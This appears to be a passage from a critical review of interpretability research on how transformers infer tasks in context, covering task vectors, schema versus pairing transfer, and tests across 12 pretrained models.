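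The analysis of failed bindings is weaker still. It covers 11 failures among 24 examples from one model with 1.3 billion parameters. In eight of the failures, the model gave the answer from a different demonstration, and in none did it give the answer it would have given without demonstrations. Kim takes this as evidence that attention to the wrong demonstration causes most failures. But the article first reports that bindings succeed 83.3% of the time for answers that were already likely under the model and 41.7% for unlikely ones, and later reverses the two figures.

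The distinction is still useful. Kim found that schemas also transferred in a task that paired letters with arbitrary numbers. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, copying the MLP output from another letter-to-number prompt had an effect of 65.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 when the output came from a different kind of prompt. The model may have retrieved the schema "answer with a number", which would be familiar from pretraining, but not the pairings. A vector that carries only the schema could pass a test that accepts any number but would fail one that requires the right number. Studies of invented codes should therefore score the schema and the pairings separately.

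### From small models to large ones

The small transformers show that one architecture can support both retrieval and learning, and that training determines which develops. They can't show how often a large language model uses each. The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 chains have no direct equivalent in language, because they depend on network size, training length and task type. Natural text also has no fixed list of equally distinct tasks. Translating into French is much like translating into Spanish, and both have something in common with finding synonyms.

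Another difference is that the artificial problems are easy to summarise. In a Markov chain, a network needs only the task and the current state to predict what comes next. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* includes an exception, in which the characters of a long string of balanced brackets appear among random tokens. The hidden states did not settle into the sum of a task vector and a token vector, because what could come next depended on brackets much earlier in the sequence. Many prompts in ordinary language also have long-range structure, so a single task vector may be the wrong description for them.

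The same study looked for the two modes in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The 12 familiar tasks, such as antonyms and country capitals, were of the kind used for function vectors. The unfamiliar tasks applied an odd change to the words, such as doubling the input or spelling the answer backwards. The researchers measured what fraction of each hidden state lay in the space spanned by the 12 familiar task vectors, from 0 for none to 1 for all. At the best layer of each model, familiar tasks scored 0.51 to 0.70. Unfamiliar tasks scored at most 0.12 in every model except Gemma-3-4B, where they scored 0.41.

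Results on the familiar tasks were much as the Bayesian account predicts. The hidden state indicated the right task out of five at about the rate of chance after one demonstration, and at least 97% of the time after four.

The low scores for unfamiliar tasks are much weaker evidence of a second mode. Ordinary prose with no task scored about as low in these models, and it scored 0.38 in Gemma-3-4B, so a low score may only mean that a prompt involves none of the 12 tasks. A well-known task outside the 12 might score just as low, and would have been a useful control. It is also uncertain how unfamiliar the odd tasks were. Puzzles, code and word games contain many first letters, repeated words and reversed spellings. Qwen2.5-7B doubled a word correctly 73% of the time, more often than it gave the right antonym (60%).

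In the small networks, the strongest evidence for two modes was that disrupting the directions for one ability left the other intact. Nobody has yet reported the equivalent experiment in these pretrained models. It would need tasks designed to be new, such as codes with randomly drawn pairings, alongside familiar tasks that use the same words and layout. If disrupting the familiar task directions stopped a model from translating but left it able to use a new code, that would be good evidence that large models also separate retrieval from learning.
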